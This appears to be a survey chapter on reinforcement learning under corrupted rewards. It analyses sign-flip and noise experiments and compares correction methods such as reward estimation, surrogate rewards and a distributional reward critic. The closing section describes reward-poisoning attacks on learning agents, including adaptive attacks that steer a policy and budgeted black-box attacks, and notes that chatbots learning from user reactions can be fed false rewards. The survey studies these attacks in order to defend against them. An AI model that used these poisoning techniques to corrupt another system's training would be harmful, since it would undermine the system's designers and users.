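At a flip rate of 70%, PPO scored 126.5 in Phoenix and 0.0 in Seaquest. With rewards flipped in both directions at this rate, the observed reward averages 0.7 on steps without a true reward and 0.3 on steps with one. The best policy for the observed reward is therefore to keep playing without ever scoring, and the Seaquest result is consistent with an agent that learned to do so. An agent that had merely failed to learn would probably have hit something by accident.

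The middle column is harder to explain. Its rewards are less noisy than those in the right-hand column, and the average gap between steps with and without a true reward is larger (0.6 instead of 0.4). PPO should therefore do better in the middle column. It did in Alien, but in Phoenix it scored less than a tenth of its right-hand column score. One possible reason is that false rewards act as a bonus for staying alive, and an agent that survives longer has more chances to score. This bonus averages 0.3 per empty step in the right-hand column and 0.1 in the middle one. But with three runs per setting and no measure of spread in the table, the Phoenix result may also be due to chance.

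The conclusion depends on how the scores are averaged. The mean score over the five games in the middle column is 38% of the mean in the left-hand column, but Phoenix dominates this figure because its scores are by far the highest. Calculating the percentage for each game first and then averaging the five percentages gives 55%.

None of these percentages is a share of the clean score, because the left-hand column already has a 10% flip rate. Wang and colleagues left the true-reward curves out of every Atari plot except Pong's to keep the plots readable, and their tables do not include clean scores. In Phoenix, the corrected agent scored 7,586 at the 10% flip rate, which suggests that the noise had already lowered the uncorrected agent's score a lot. The released code includes a script for training on true rewards, so other researchers can measure the clean scores.

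### Exploration and sign flips at the goal

How far an agent's performance falls depends on more than the flip rate. Majadas and colleagues tested whether the amount of exploration matters, using the 20-by-20 mazes whose goals change the sign of their reward with a fixed probability. The agents learned tables of values with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The goals lay 20 to 25 steps from the start, one move in ten went in an unintended direction, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps. The results are averages over 50 mazes.

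In the first experiment, each agent learned from true rewards for 1,000 episodes before the sign flips began. Some agents explored by acting at random with a fixed probability ε. When 30% of the goal rewards changed sign, all of these agents got much worse within a few episodes. Those with a low but nonzero ε then partly recovered, but the agent that never explored did not. Above 40%, every learned policy failed, and only agents that acted mostly at random still occasionally reached a goal.

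Bias alone can't explain this, because going to the goal remains the best policy as long as fewer than half of the rewards change sign. The expected reward at a goal worth 1 is 0.4 when 30% of rewards change sign and 0.2 when 40% do, and every other square gives zero.

The fixed learning rate of 0.125 probably explains this. At a 30% flip rate, the agent's estimate for stepping onto the goal averages 0.4, and three false rewards in a row lower it to about −0.06. Every move that avoids the goal then looks better, so the agent stays away and collects no more rewards that could correct the estimate. Any three consecutive visits have a 2.7% chance of all giving false rewards. At a 40% flip rate, the estimate averages 0.2, so two false rewards in a row are enough, and the chance for any two consecutive visits is 16%. An occasional random step can bring the agent back to the goal, which would explain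 why agents did better with a little exploration than with none. Majadas and colleagues also identify consecutive flips as the main cause of the damage.

Agents that used softmax exploration, which chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ) for a temperature τ, did not recover even partly. This makes sense because softmax depends on the size of the gaps between Q-values. With τ at 0.1, an action whose Q-value is 0.3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. If sign flips shrink the gap to 0.12, it is only about 3 times as likely, so the agent acts more randomly because its rewards are smaller. An agent with a fixed ε responds only to which Q-value is highest, so shrinking all the values by the same factor does not change its behaviour.

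In the second experiment, ε fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes. When fewer than 30% of rewards changed sign, the agent needed only a few more steps than normal to reach a goal, even if the sign flips began in the first episode. At 30% or 40%, its policy got worse late in training, once it had nearly stopped exploring. At 50% and above, it was lost in every episode, as the theory predicts, because the average reward for reaching the goal is then zero or negative.

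Majadas and colleagues conclude that agents are more robust with a low exploration rate than with a high one, and that a falling rate is better than a fixed one. The first conclusion holds only for fixed rates, since the agent with the falling rate began by acting entirely at random. They tested only one kind of task, and their agents stored values in tables instead of networks. A deep network shares its weights between states, so a false reward at the goal would change the values of many other squares directly.

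### Simulated robots

Sign flips are a natural model for games with a few possible rewards. Simulated robots earn continuous rewards, such as forward speed, so experimenters more often add noise or replace rewards with random numbers. Chen and colleagues did both with PPO on four MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, Reacher, Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. They averaged the noisy scores over 20 seeds and several noise levels, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 for added noise and 10% to 40% of rewards replaced.

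| Rewards during training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,222 | −4.9 |
| With bell-curve noise added | 2,699 | 2,736 | 2,049 | −10.1 |
| Some replaced by numbers from −1 to 1 | 2,744 | 2,779 | 1,955 | −7.7 |
| Some replaced by numbers from the task's full reward range | 2,649 | 2,030 | 1,929 | −31.4 |

These losses are mild compared with the Atari results. Agents kept between 87% and 92% of their clean score on Walker2d and at least 77% on HalfCheetah. Under all three kinds of noise, the expected reward equals the true reward apart from a positive scale and a constant shift. HalfCheetah and Reacher episodes always run to the step limit, so neither the scale nor the shift can change the best policy there. Any loss in these two tasks must come from variance, which makes learning slower or less reliable within a fixed amount of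 training. The loss was largest on Reacher, as expected for a task with such small rewards.

The scores are averages over noise levels, so they may combine a collapse at the highest level with little change at the lowest. Chen and colleagues also moved rewards between intervals, at rates of up to 70%, and report that every method they tested did worse as the rate rose.

Gao and colleagues studied much rarer errors in SAC. After every 50 steps, they added a random number drawn from a bell curve with an average of 1 to one reward. Compared with its results on clean rewards, SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, but better on Hopper. They attribute the worse results to value estimates that keep shifting with the noise.

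The disturbance adds only 0.02 per step on average, or 20 points over 1,000 steps, while SAC's clean score on HalfCheetah in the same paper is 8,672, so it is surprising that it had any visible effect. The comparison uses learning curves from ten runs, with shaded bands extending half a standard deviation on either side. A 95% confidence interval for ten runs would be wider, about 0.7 standard deviations each way, so curves with separate bands may still differ by chance. Gao and colleagues also measured the gap between the agent's Q-values and its actual returns. In the agent they designed to withstand noise, this error rose noticeably while the score hardly changed, so value error is a poor substitute for the score.

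### When noise raises the score

In the results from Chen and colleagues, PPO scored 25% to 29% higher on Hopper with noisy rewards than with clean ones. On HalfCheetah, two of the three kinds of noise raised the score by 4% to 6%, though one of those two higher scores, 2736.3, needs caution because the same number appears in the paper for a different method trained on clean rewards. SAC also improved on Hopper with noisy rewards in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

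The usual explanation is that noise makes the agent explore more. An agent that settles early on a mediocre way of hopping stops trying alternatives, and noise may keep it trying them. For example, suppose that two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1 and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If the agent updates both equally often, the worse action has the higher estimate about 38% of the time, so even an agent that always picks the higher estimate will often try it.

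PPO has no such estimates for individual actions, but noise can have a similar effect. Many implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Noise increases this standard deviation, which shrinks the part of each advantage that reflects real differences between actions. The policy then shifts more slowly towards the action that is currently most probable, so the agent keeps trying other actions for longer.

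Chen and colleagues write that mild noise appears to help PPO explore, and cite Wang and colleagues among others who saw the same effect. But Wang and colleagues' agents sometimes learned faster than with true rewards when the noise was slight and the surrogate reward had removed its bias. They conjecture that adding noise and then removing the bias creates extra exploration. On CartPole with a flip rate of 10%, their DQN agent scored 187.2 without the correction and the maximum of 200 with it. Their results therefore support a benefit from extra variance, but not from biased errors.

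Gao and colleagues offer another version of this explanation, in which the positive noise makes SAC overestimate values and the overestimates encourage it to explore. Exploration would fit the scores in all three papers, but none of the researchers measured it, for example by counting how many different situations the agents visited.

A positive bias might also have contributed to the SAC result by rewarding the robot for staying upright, since Hopper's episodes end when it falls. But the bias is very small, at 0.02 per step, and it can't explain the PPO result with bell-curve noise, which averages zero.

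A weak baseline is a more serious possibility. Chen and colleagues' three noisy Hopper scores are all compared with the same clean score of 2,123. On the same clean rewards, two agents that learned from a network's predictions of the reward scored 2,689 and 2,754, about as high as PPO with noise. Plain PPO may have been so poorly tuned for Hopper that almost any change to the rewards helped. Prediction errors are also a kind of noise, so these scores do not rule out better exploration as the explanation. A fairer test would compare the noisy agent with a clean one whose exploration the researchers had tuned. If the two scored the same, the noise would only be making up for a bad exploration setting.

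Some researchers have nevertheless tried to use the effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers who have the true reward might deliberately add noise to it and then cancel the bias. *Reward space noise for exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2021) studies perturbing rewards to drive exploration, where most algorithms perturb actions. Unlike with corruption, the designer chooses the size and average of deliberate noise and can switch it off. That control matters because every kind of noise that raised PPO's score on Hopper lowered it on Reacher.

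## Estimating the true reward during training

A corrupted reward usually carries some information about the true one. A program can therefore estimate the true reward after each step and give the agent that estimate instead of the observed reward, without changing the rest of the learning algorithm. But the program has only the observed rewards to work from, so its designer has to assume something about the errors. The methods below assume that the errors average to zero, that they follow a confusion matrix, or that the true value is the one that appears most often.

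### Predicting the average reward

Romoff and colleagues train an extra network to predict the reward of each step by reducing the squared difference between its output R̂ and the observed reward. They then replace the observed reward in the target with R̂, so the target becomes R̂ + γV(s′).

The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average observed reward. Under zero-mean noise, this average is the true reward. If a table stores the average of N independent rewards for the same transition, the noise variance falls by a factor of N, so 16 rewards reduce a variance of 0.16 to 0.01. The variance of the whole target falls by

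(1 − 1/N) (Var[r] + 2 Cov[r, γV(s′)])

The covariance is zero if the noise is independent of the next state. The method could increase the variance only if high rewards tended to precede low-value states.

The same averaging prevents the network from removing a bias. At CartPole's 70% flip rate, for example, it would learn to predict −0.4, however much data it had.

The reward network also needs the right inputs. Romoff and colleagues used only the state for Atari, where rewards often arrive several steps after the action that earned them. In the robot-arm task Reacher, however, the reward depends on the action because it includes a penalty for large motor forces. With clean rewards, an agent whose reward network received only the state scored −99.9 on Reacher, compared with −6.5 for plain PPO.

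Early in training, the network's reward predictions are arbitrary, and some runs diverged. Romoff and colleagues fixed this by mixing the predicted reward with the observed reward and reducing the observed reward's share to zero over the first fifth of training.

### How large the gains are

Romoff and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method related to PPO. They added Gaussian noise to the rewards and averaged the results of three runs of 10 million steps each. They compared each result with the better of two baselines, plain A2C and a version that also learns to predict rewards but still trains on the observed ones. They report the gain as the difference in score divided by the gap between the better baseline's score and a random policy's score.

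The method lowered scores by 8.69% on average when there was no noise, with drops of 38% in Q\*bert and 30% in Seaquest. It raised them by 13%, 263%, 685% and 633% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. The table shows the scores for a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Game | Plain A2C, no noise | Better comparison agent, noise 0.3 | Predicted rewards, noise 0.3 | Reported gain |
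|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,152 | 398 | 943 | 876% |
| Breakout | 252 | 30 | 222 | 682% |
| Pong | 10.0 | −20.4 | −15.1 | 1,883% |
| Q\*bert | 4,540 | 713 | 3,218 | 457% |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 297 | 468 | 75% |
| Space Invaders | 630 | 301 | 508 | 136% |

Pong has the largest percentage gain, although its agent still lost by about 15 points on average. The percentage is so large because the comparison agent scored only about 0.3 points above a random policy's −20.7, and the improvement of 5.3 points is divided by that 0.3. A more informative scale sets a random policy at 0% and plain A2C with clean rewards at 100%. On this scale, the comparison agents averaged 13% under this noise and the agents with predicted rewards averaged 52%, which is a substantial improvement but only about half of the clean performance.

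The results for simulated robots have the same problem. When 40% of HalfCheetah's rewards were replaced with random numbers, estimating the true reward raised the score from −305 to 368. This counts as a gain of 2,044% because the starting score was so close to a random policy's −272. Plain PPO scored 1,392 on clean rewards.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) later found much less benefit. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the study of PPO on four robot tasks discussed earlier, reward estimation did about as well as plain PPO on average. On HalfCheetah with a noise level of 1.5, PPO scored 2,660 and reward estimation scored 2,881, a difference smaller than the combined standard errors. In Romoff and colleagues' experiments, PPO's score had fallen from 1,392 to −131 at a noise level of only 0.4.

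Reward scaling may explain this difference. When Romoff and colleagues replaced 95% of HalfCheetah's rewards with zeros, the mean squared change was 0.004, which implies a typical reward of about 0.065. But an agent that scores 1,392 in 1,000 steps earns about 1.4 per step, so their software seems to have shrunk the rewards before adding the noise. If so, their noise level of 0.4 was about six times the typical reward, whereas the later study's noise level of 1.5 was about half its typical reward. Reward estimation may well be worth using when the noise is much larger than the reward, but when noise is mild the network's errors can cancel the benefit. On Hopper at a noise level of 0.1, for example, the observed rewards had a mean squared error of 0.010 and the predicted rewards had one of 0.012.

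### Predicting the variance as a side task

An agent can also learn how noisy its rewards are and give less weight to the noisy ones. Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, added a branch that predicts a variance v to A3C, a close relative of A2C. In both methods, many copies of the agent play in parallel, but in A3C each copy updates the shared network without waiting for the others. The value estimate V and the variance v are trained together to minimize

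(V − r)² / (2v) + ½ log v

where r is the reward signal that V should match. An error counts ten times as much where v is 0.05 as where v is 0.5. The logarithm stops the network from making v large everywhere to escape its errors.

Suzuki and Ogata trained agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pong with a noise variance of 0, 0.03 or 0.05, using five runs at each level. The agent with the variance branch learned faster than the same network without it in all three games at every noise level, but both reached about the same top score. The advantage was largest at 0.03, and at 0.05 the results of the agent with the branch also got worse.

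The improvement may not have come from handling noise, since the agent also learned faster when there was none. The added noise had the same variance in every state, so it gave no reason to weight some states more than others. The branch may have helped in another way, for instance by reducing the weight of states whose returns are hard to predict. It cannot correct biased rewards, because within any one state the formula is still smallest when V equals the average signal.

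### Surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues deal with bias by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true reward. They adapted the idea from a 2013 method for training classifiers on data with wrong labels.

Suppose the true reward is either r₊ or r₋. Let e₊ be the probability that r₊ arrives as r₋, and e₋ the probability that r₋ arrives as r₊. The agent will receive R̂₊ whenever it observes r₊, and R̂₋ whenever it observes r₋. For the averages to be right, these two values must satisfy

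(1 − e₊) R̂₊ + e₊ R̂₋ = r₊

e₋ R̂₊ + (1 − e₋) R̂₋ = r₋

Solving the equations gives

R̂₊ = [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

R̂₋ = [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

In the CartPole experiment with a 70% flip rate, e₊ is 0.7 and e₋ is 0. An observed 1 becomes (1 + 0.7)/0.3 = 5.67, and an observed −1 stays at −1. The corrected reward averages 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1, which is the true reward, but its variance is about 9.3, compared with 0.84 for the observed reward.

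With more than two reward values, there is one equation for each value. Together, the equations are CR̂ = R, where C is the confusion matrix, R lists the true values and R̂ lists the surrogates. The solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R. The inverse does not exist if we cannot distinguish the true values from one another using the observed rewards, for example because two rows of C are identical.

As e₊ + e₋ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the surrogates become very large. If the true values are 1 and −1 and the flip rates sum to 0.9, the two surrogates are 20 apart. When the sum is exactly 1, the observed reward is independent of the true reward, so no method could recover the true reward. Above 1, the formula works again but reverses the order of the two surrogates, because an observed r₊ is now evidence for r₋. Wang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with a known matrix converges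 to the true optimal values. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is about 11 in the CartPole example and 100 when the rates sum to 0.9.

When the reward has only two possible values, the surrogate is a scaled and shifted copy of the observed reward. In the CartPole example, it equals 3.33 times the observed reward plus 2.33. Scaling enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the true reward easier to detect. The shift helps here by making the average reward per step positive, so keeping the pole up becomes the best policy again.

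A partial correction can be enough. Wang and colleagues suggest using a weighted average of the observed and surrogate rewards to limit the variance. With equal weights, the average reward in the example is 0.3 and the variance is 3.9, so balancing the pole is still the best policy.

In Pong, the symmetric noise only swaps 1 and −1, so the correction multiplies every reward by 1/(1 − 2ω), where ω is the noise weight. When ω is below 0.5, this factor is positive, and the best policy stays the same even without the correction. When ω is 0.7, the factor is −2.5, which restores the correct sign of the expected reward. Wang and colleagues' corrected PPO agents learned Pong well at noise weights from 0.6 to 0.9.

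### Estimating the confusion matrix by majority vote

Designers rarely know the confusion matrix, so Wang and colleagues also estimate it during training. For each combination of state and action, their algorithm stores the observed rewards and takes the most common value as the true one. For each estimated true reward, it then counts how often each value appeared. For example, if the stored rewards for a state and action are eight 1s and two −1s, the algorithm takes 1 as the true reward, which gives an estimated flip rate of 20%. This method requires the true reward for a given state and action to always be the same.

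The algorithm also needs repeated visits to the same state. Wang and colleagues divided CartPole's continuous states into 80 groups. For Atari, they treated 32 consecutive frames as one state and kept the rewards of the latest 1,000 such states. True rewards are rare in most Atari games, so the majority vote should be zero in nearly every group when flip rates are low. That leaves very little data for estimating how often a true reward of 1 is flipped to 0.

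A majority vote should fail completely when the wrong value is more common than the right one. At the 70% flip rate in CartPole, −1 is the majority value in almost every state. The algorithm would therefore estimate that the true reward is −1 and that 30% of rewards are flipped to 1. Its surrogate rewards would then average about −1, which is worse than the uncorrected average of −0.4, and the agent should learn to drop the pole.

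Yet Wang and colleagues report that the estimated flip rates converged to the true ones for rates up to 90%, and that the corrected agents balanced the pole well. The observed rewards alone cannot show whether the flip rate is above one half, because a true 1 that flips 70% of the time produces the same data as a true −1 that flips 30% of the time, as in the mirror-image argument behind the No Free Lunch theorem. The experiment must have used other information, such as the fact that CartPole's true reward is 1 or that the flip rate was above one half. The published algorithm does not include a step that uses such information, so a designer should not rely on the algorithm when more than half of the rewards may be wrong.

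### Scores with surrogate rewards

On CartPole at the 70% flip rate, correcting rewards with the true matrix raised DQN's score from 17.2 to 185.8, out of a maximum of 200, and using an estimated matrix raised it to 189.3. Q-learning rose from 56.6 to 177.6 and 172.1, respectively. There is less to correct when fewer rewards flip, and correction sometimes lowered scores. At the 10% flip rate, using the true matrix lowered Q-learning's score from 170.0 to 165.8 and Dueling DQN's from 187.8 to 181.4, although differences this small may be due to chance.

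CartPole is an easy test of the method because every step has the same true reward and the agent needs only a positive average. Atari is harder because the agent has to distinguish rewarded steps from unrewarded ones. The table shows PPO's scores with rewards flipped in both directions.

| Game | 30%, uncorrected | 30%, true matrix | 30%, estimated matrix | 70%, uncorrected | 70%, true matrix | 70%, estimated matrix |
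|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 | 495 | 1,806 | 1,618 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 | 380 | 4,089 | 4,529 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 | 127 | 4,970 | 2,792 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 | 492 | 1,448 | 1,917 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 | 0 | 493 | 329 |

The correction helped in most cases. In Seaquest at a flip rate of 30%, however, the estimated matrix lowered the score from 408.7 to 262.4, and in Phoenix it made no difference. At 10%, even the true matrix lowered the score in Alien, from 1,835 to 1,737.

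The two columns for the true matrix show how much chance affects these scores. When the matrix is known, flipping 70% of rewards is the same problem as flipping 30%, because the surrogates are 1.75 and −0.75 in both cases and appear with the same probabilities. Yet the columns differ by 3% in Carnival and 32% in Seaquest. The drop from 408.7 to 262.4 is 36%, so chance could account for most of it. The Seaquest scores also need caution because two versions of the paper attribute the score of 728 at the 30% rate to different agents. One attributes it to the uncorrected agent, as in the table in the previous section, and the other to the agent with the true matrix, as here.

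Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 119.8% on the Atari games at the 30% rate and 757.4% at 70%, both with the true matrix. These figures compare the total score over the five games with and without correction. The correction looks six times as effective at 70% only because the uncorrected total fell from 5,577 to 1,494. The corrected total hardly changed, from 12,258 to 12,806.

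Chen and colleagues tested surrogate rewards again on a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 500, using 50 runs per setting. With 10% of rewards flipped, plain DQN scored 394, while DQN with surrogate rewards scored 264 using the true confusion matrix and 340 using an estimated one. The correction helped at 20% and 30%, where using the true matrix raised the score by about 70 points, but not at 40%. They did not test flip rates above one half, where the correction should matter most.

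They also applied the true matrix to the four robot tasks. With 10 reward intervals and half the rewards corrupted, it raised PPO's score on Hopper from 2,188 to 2,632 but lowered it on Walker2d from 1,464 to 884. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The surrogate depends only on the observed reward, so it does not use information from similar states about the true reward. The method also needs a scaling factor for the surrogates, which a designer cannot tune without the true rewards.

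### Predicting the reward by classification

The distributional reward critic, which Chen and colleagues introduced, combines a reward network with a model of how the errors arise. It divides the range of possible rewards into intervals of equal length and trains a network to predict which interval the observed reward will fall in. The inputs are the state, the action and the next state, and the output is a probability for each interval. The method assumes that the true reward's interval is the most common one, and shifts the observed reward there:

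r̂ = r̃ + ℓ(ŷ − ỹ)

Here r̃ is the observed reward, ỹ the number of its interval, ŷ the interval to which the network assigns the highest probability, and ℓ the length of an interval.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 6, divided into six intervals of length 1. A true reward of 2.4 belongs to interval 2, counting from 0. An error moves it to interval 5, so the agent observes 5.4. If the network has learned that interval 2 is the most likely, the corrected reward is 5.4 + (2 − 5) = 2.4. This matches the true reward exactly because the corruption in this model shifts a reward by a whole number of intervals.

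Predicting the average observed reward can put rewards in the wrong order under the same corruption. If 70% of rewards move to another interval, with every other interval equally likely, the observed rewards average 3.32 when the true reward is 2.9 but only 2.58 when it is 3.0. This happens because averaging shrinks the differences between intervals while leaving differences within an interval at full size.

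The standard loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. It treats all wrong answers alike. Early in training, most of a running robot's rewards fall in the same interval, so the network can do well by always predicting that interval, and it is slow to recognize the first good rewards. Ordinal cross-entropy multiplies the loss by

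1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1)

where n is the number of intervals. With six intervals, an observation next to the predicted interval gets a weight of 1.2 and one at the opposite end gets 2, so rare high rewards have more influence. Averaged over all noise settings, this change raised the score on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127 and on Hopper from 2,199 to 2,678.

### Choosing the number of intervals

The designer may not know how many intervals the corruption uses. If the network uses a different number, its shifts do not match those of the corruption, and the corrected reward is slightly wrong even with unlimited data. A multiple of the right number also works in theory, but using more intervals requires more data.

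The training loss can help identify the right number of intervals. Suppose an observed reward falls in one of three intervals with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.95. If the network merges the last two intervals, the minimum falls to 0.67. If it splits each interval in half, the minimum stays at 0.95, because for any given true reward the observed reward can still fall in only three of the six intervals. The loss therefore rises with the number of intervals up to the right number, and then levels off.

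The general version of the method trains several networks with different numbers of intervals. In each round, the networks vote on the number of intervals at which the loss levels off, with older votes counting for less. The network with the winning number supplies the rewards. The method also estimates the range of rewards as the 1st to 99th percentile of those observed in the latest 20 rounds. Using all past rewards instead lowered the clean score on HalfCheetah from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many low rewards from early training kept the estimated maximum too low.

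The extra networks add little training time on these small tasks. A run took 26 minutes with plain PPO, 30 with a single classifier and 34 with the general version.

### Where the classifier works

The main test of the distributional reward critic used PPO on the four robot tasks, with 10% to 70% of rewards moved to another interval. The classifier was best or within 5% of the best in 44 of the 48 settings, compared with 11 for reward estimation, the strongest of the older methods. The table shows the scores with 10 intervals and 50% of rewards corrupted.

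| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Reward estimation | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate reward, true matrix | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| Classifier, intervals known | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| Classifier, intervals estimated | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

With known intervals, the classifier came close to PPO's scores with uncorrupted rewards (2,123, 2,621, 2,222 and −4.9), so it removed most of the damage. But the corruption in these tests has exactly the form that the method assumes. It shifts rewards by whole intervals and leaves the true interval the most common.

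The method did worst where that assumption barely held. With six intervals and 70% corruption, a reward stays in its own interval 30% of the time and, if the others are equally likely, moves to each of them 14% of the time. Ordinal cross-entropy doubles the weight of the most distant interval, so a wrong interval can have a weighted probability of 0.28, against 0.30 for the correct one. The classifier with known intervals scored −3 on HalfCheetah in this setting. With 16 intervals and the same corruption rate, each wrong interval is much less likely, and the classifier scored 2,250.

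The version that estimates the intervals also handled noise it was not designed for. Under Gaussian noise and random replacement, it was best or close to best in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 7 for reward estimation. Its clearest advantage was on Reacher with some rewards replaced by random numbers from the task's full reward range, where it scored −8.4, compared with −31.4 for plain PPO and −43.5 for reward estimation.

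Besides the robot tasks, Chen and colleagues tested only CartPole and Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pendulum and holds it upright. None of these tasks uses images, so the results do not show whether the classifier could learn rewards from Atari frames.

### When errors depend on the state

All three approaches can fail when errors depend on the state, because they infer the true reward in a state mainly from the rewards observed there. If a robot's sensor always reports 1 in the shower, the average and the majority vote are both 1 and the most likely interval contains 1, so none of these methods would correct the reading.

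The classifier can handle less extreme cases, where error rates vary between states but the true interval remains the most common in each, because its predictions depend on the state. Chen and colleagues did not test this, since the errors in their experiments depended only on the true reward.

Surrogate rewards computed from a single confusion matrix would be wrong wherever the flip rates differ from the average. Wang and colleagues proposed a separate matrix for each state but did not test it. Each matrix would need enough data from its own state. Their bound on the number of samples needed would then depend on the state with the least informative rewards, and it would be infinite if the observed reward in even one state gave no information about the true reward.

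A network that predicts rewards for many similar states might smooth out an isolated false reading. But if the reading leads the agent to keep returning to that state, it makes up a growing share of the network's training data.

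## Deliberate attacks on the reward signal

Methods that estimate the true reward rely on errors following a regular pattern, such as averaging to zero or matching a fixed confusion matrix. An attacker can avoid these patterns and alter only the rewards that matter most, so a few false rewards may do more damage than many random ones. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards as one of five targets for attackers, alongside the environment, observations, actions and policies.

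### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

An attacker needs some access to the rewards. Recommender systems and chatbots may learn from clicks or from users' reactions, which any user can fake. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a chatbot that compliments a user, gets an angry reply and treats it as a negative reward. A company that trains its agent in someone else's simulator, or pays another company to train it, has to trust that outside party with the whole reward signal.

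Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the learning algorithm and can read the agent's current Q-values or weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment.

The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. It can cap the number of altered steps, the change at any one step, the total change in an episode or the total change over all of training. Papers use different caps, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, adding 25 points to 1% of rewards and adding 0.25 points to every reward produce the same total change, but only the first satisfies a cap of 1% of steps.

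An attacker may want the agent to learn any policy with a low true return (an untargeted attack) or a particular policy that the attacker has chosen (a targeted attack). Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a targeted attack can be harder to notice, because the chosen policy may score well on the designers' measure and still behave unsafely.

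### Attackers who can see inside the agent

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), Han, Rubinstein and colleagues trained a double DQN with prioritized replay to defend a simulated network of 32 computers. An intruder controls three of them at the start and tries to reach a critical server. The agent can isolate or reconnect computers and move the server. With correct rewards, the agent learned to isolate four computers, which kept 21 safe.

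In one attack, the attacker sees each batch of records that the agent draws for training and flips the sign of one to five rewards in it. It may flip the rewards of at most 5% of the agent's experiences during training, and it chooses the flips that increase the agent's loss the most. Suppose a record has a reward of 0.5, the episode ends there, and the agent's estimate is 0.8. Because the episode ends, the target equals the reward, which is 0.3 below the estimate. Flipping the reward to −0.5 puts the target 1.3 below the estimate, so the loss rises sharply.

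The attack increased the loss, but the agent still learned the best actions, sometimes only after a long delay. One reason may be that a higher loss does not always mean a worse policy. If false rewards lower the values of all actions in a state equally, the loss rises but the agent's choice does not change. The attack might have done lasting damage if it had concentrated on one important action. If that action made up 8% of the agent's experiences, an attacker able to corrupt 5% of all experiences could flip more than 60% of the action's rewards, which would make a good action look bad on average.

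Han and colleagues did far more damage by falsifying the agent's observations. When the attacker could misreport the condition of any two computers at each step, the number of computers saved fell from 21 to 3.3 on average. But this attacker could alter every experience instead of one in twenty, so the comparison does not show that observations are more vulnerable than rewards.

Zhang and colleagues studied attackers who adapt to what the agent has learned so far. Their main example is a row of five squares with a goal at the right end. The attacker's target policy is for the agent to walk into the wall on the leftmost square and head right everywhere else. A non-adaptive attack, which gives each action in each state a fixed false reward, can succeed only after the agent reaches the left end by chance. The agent moves at random one step in ten, so under the target policy it goes left on only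 5% of its steps, and each extra square multiplies the waiting time by about 19. An adaptive attack first uses false rewards to lead the agent to the left end, then teaches it the rest of the target policy.

A non-adaptive attack limited to changes of 0.2 per step took about 9,430 steps to impose the target policy, while an adaptive attack with a limit of 1 took about 30. Non-adaptive attacks gained little from higher limits, so most of the difference in speed comes from adapting. At a limit of 0.1, adapting no longer helped. The agent's learning rate of 0.9 also made the adaptive attack easier, because a single false reward moves an estimate nine-tenths of the way to its new target.

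Zhang and colleagues then attacked a DQN that had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole for the full 200 steps and was still training. The adaptive attacker was a reinforcement learning agent that received the DQN's internal state and learned which false rewards lowered the DQN's score. To keep this input small, they froze every layer of the DQN except the last. For comparison, a naive attacker subtracted 1.1 from every reward, so each step of balancing earned −0.1 instead of 1. The DQN's performance fell much faster under the adaptive attack.

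The experiment used a single small task with most of the network frozen, so it gives little evidence of how quickly such an attack would work on a full DQN. The attacker also needs to practise on a simulation of the agent's learning, which few outsiders could do. But the experiment shows that good initial performance doesn't protect an agent that keeps learning from rewards an attacker can alter.

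### Attacks that need no knowledge of the algorithm

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes a much weaker attacker, who does not know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and lacks the memory or computing power to learn from past observations. The attacker can alter the reward at only a limited number of steps, with caps on the change per step and the total change per episode.

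Their baseline attack picks steps at random and changes the reward at each by the same amount. On average, this adds a constant to every reward, which cannot change the best policy unless the agent's actions affect the length of an episode. Even then, the shift is small. In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the attacker may change 1% of rewards by 25 points each, which averages 0.25 points per step. A good policy earns about 3.5 per step, so hopping is still well worthwhile.

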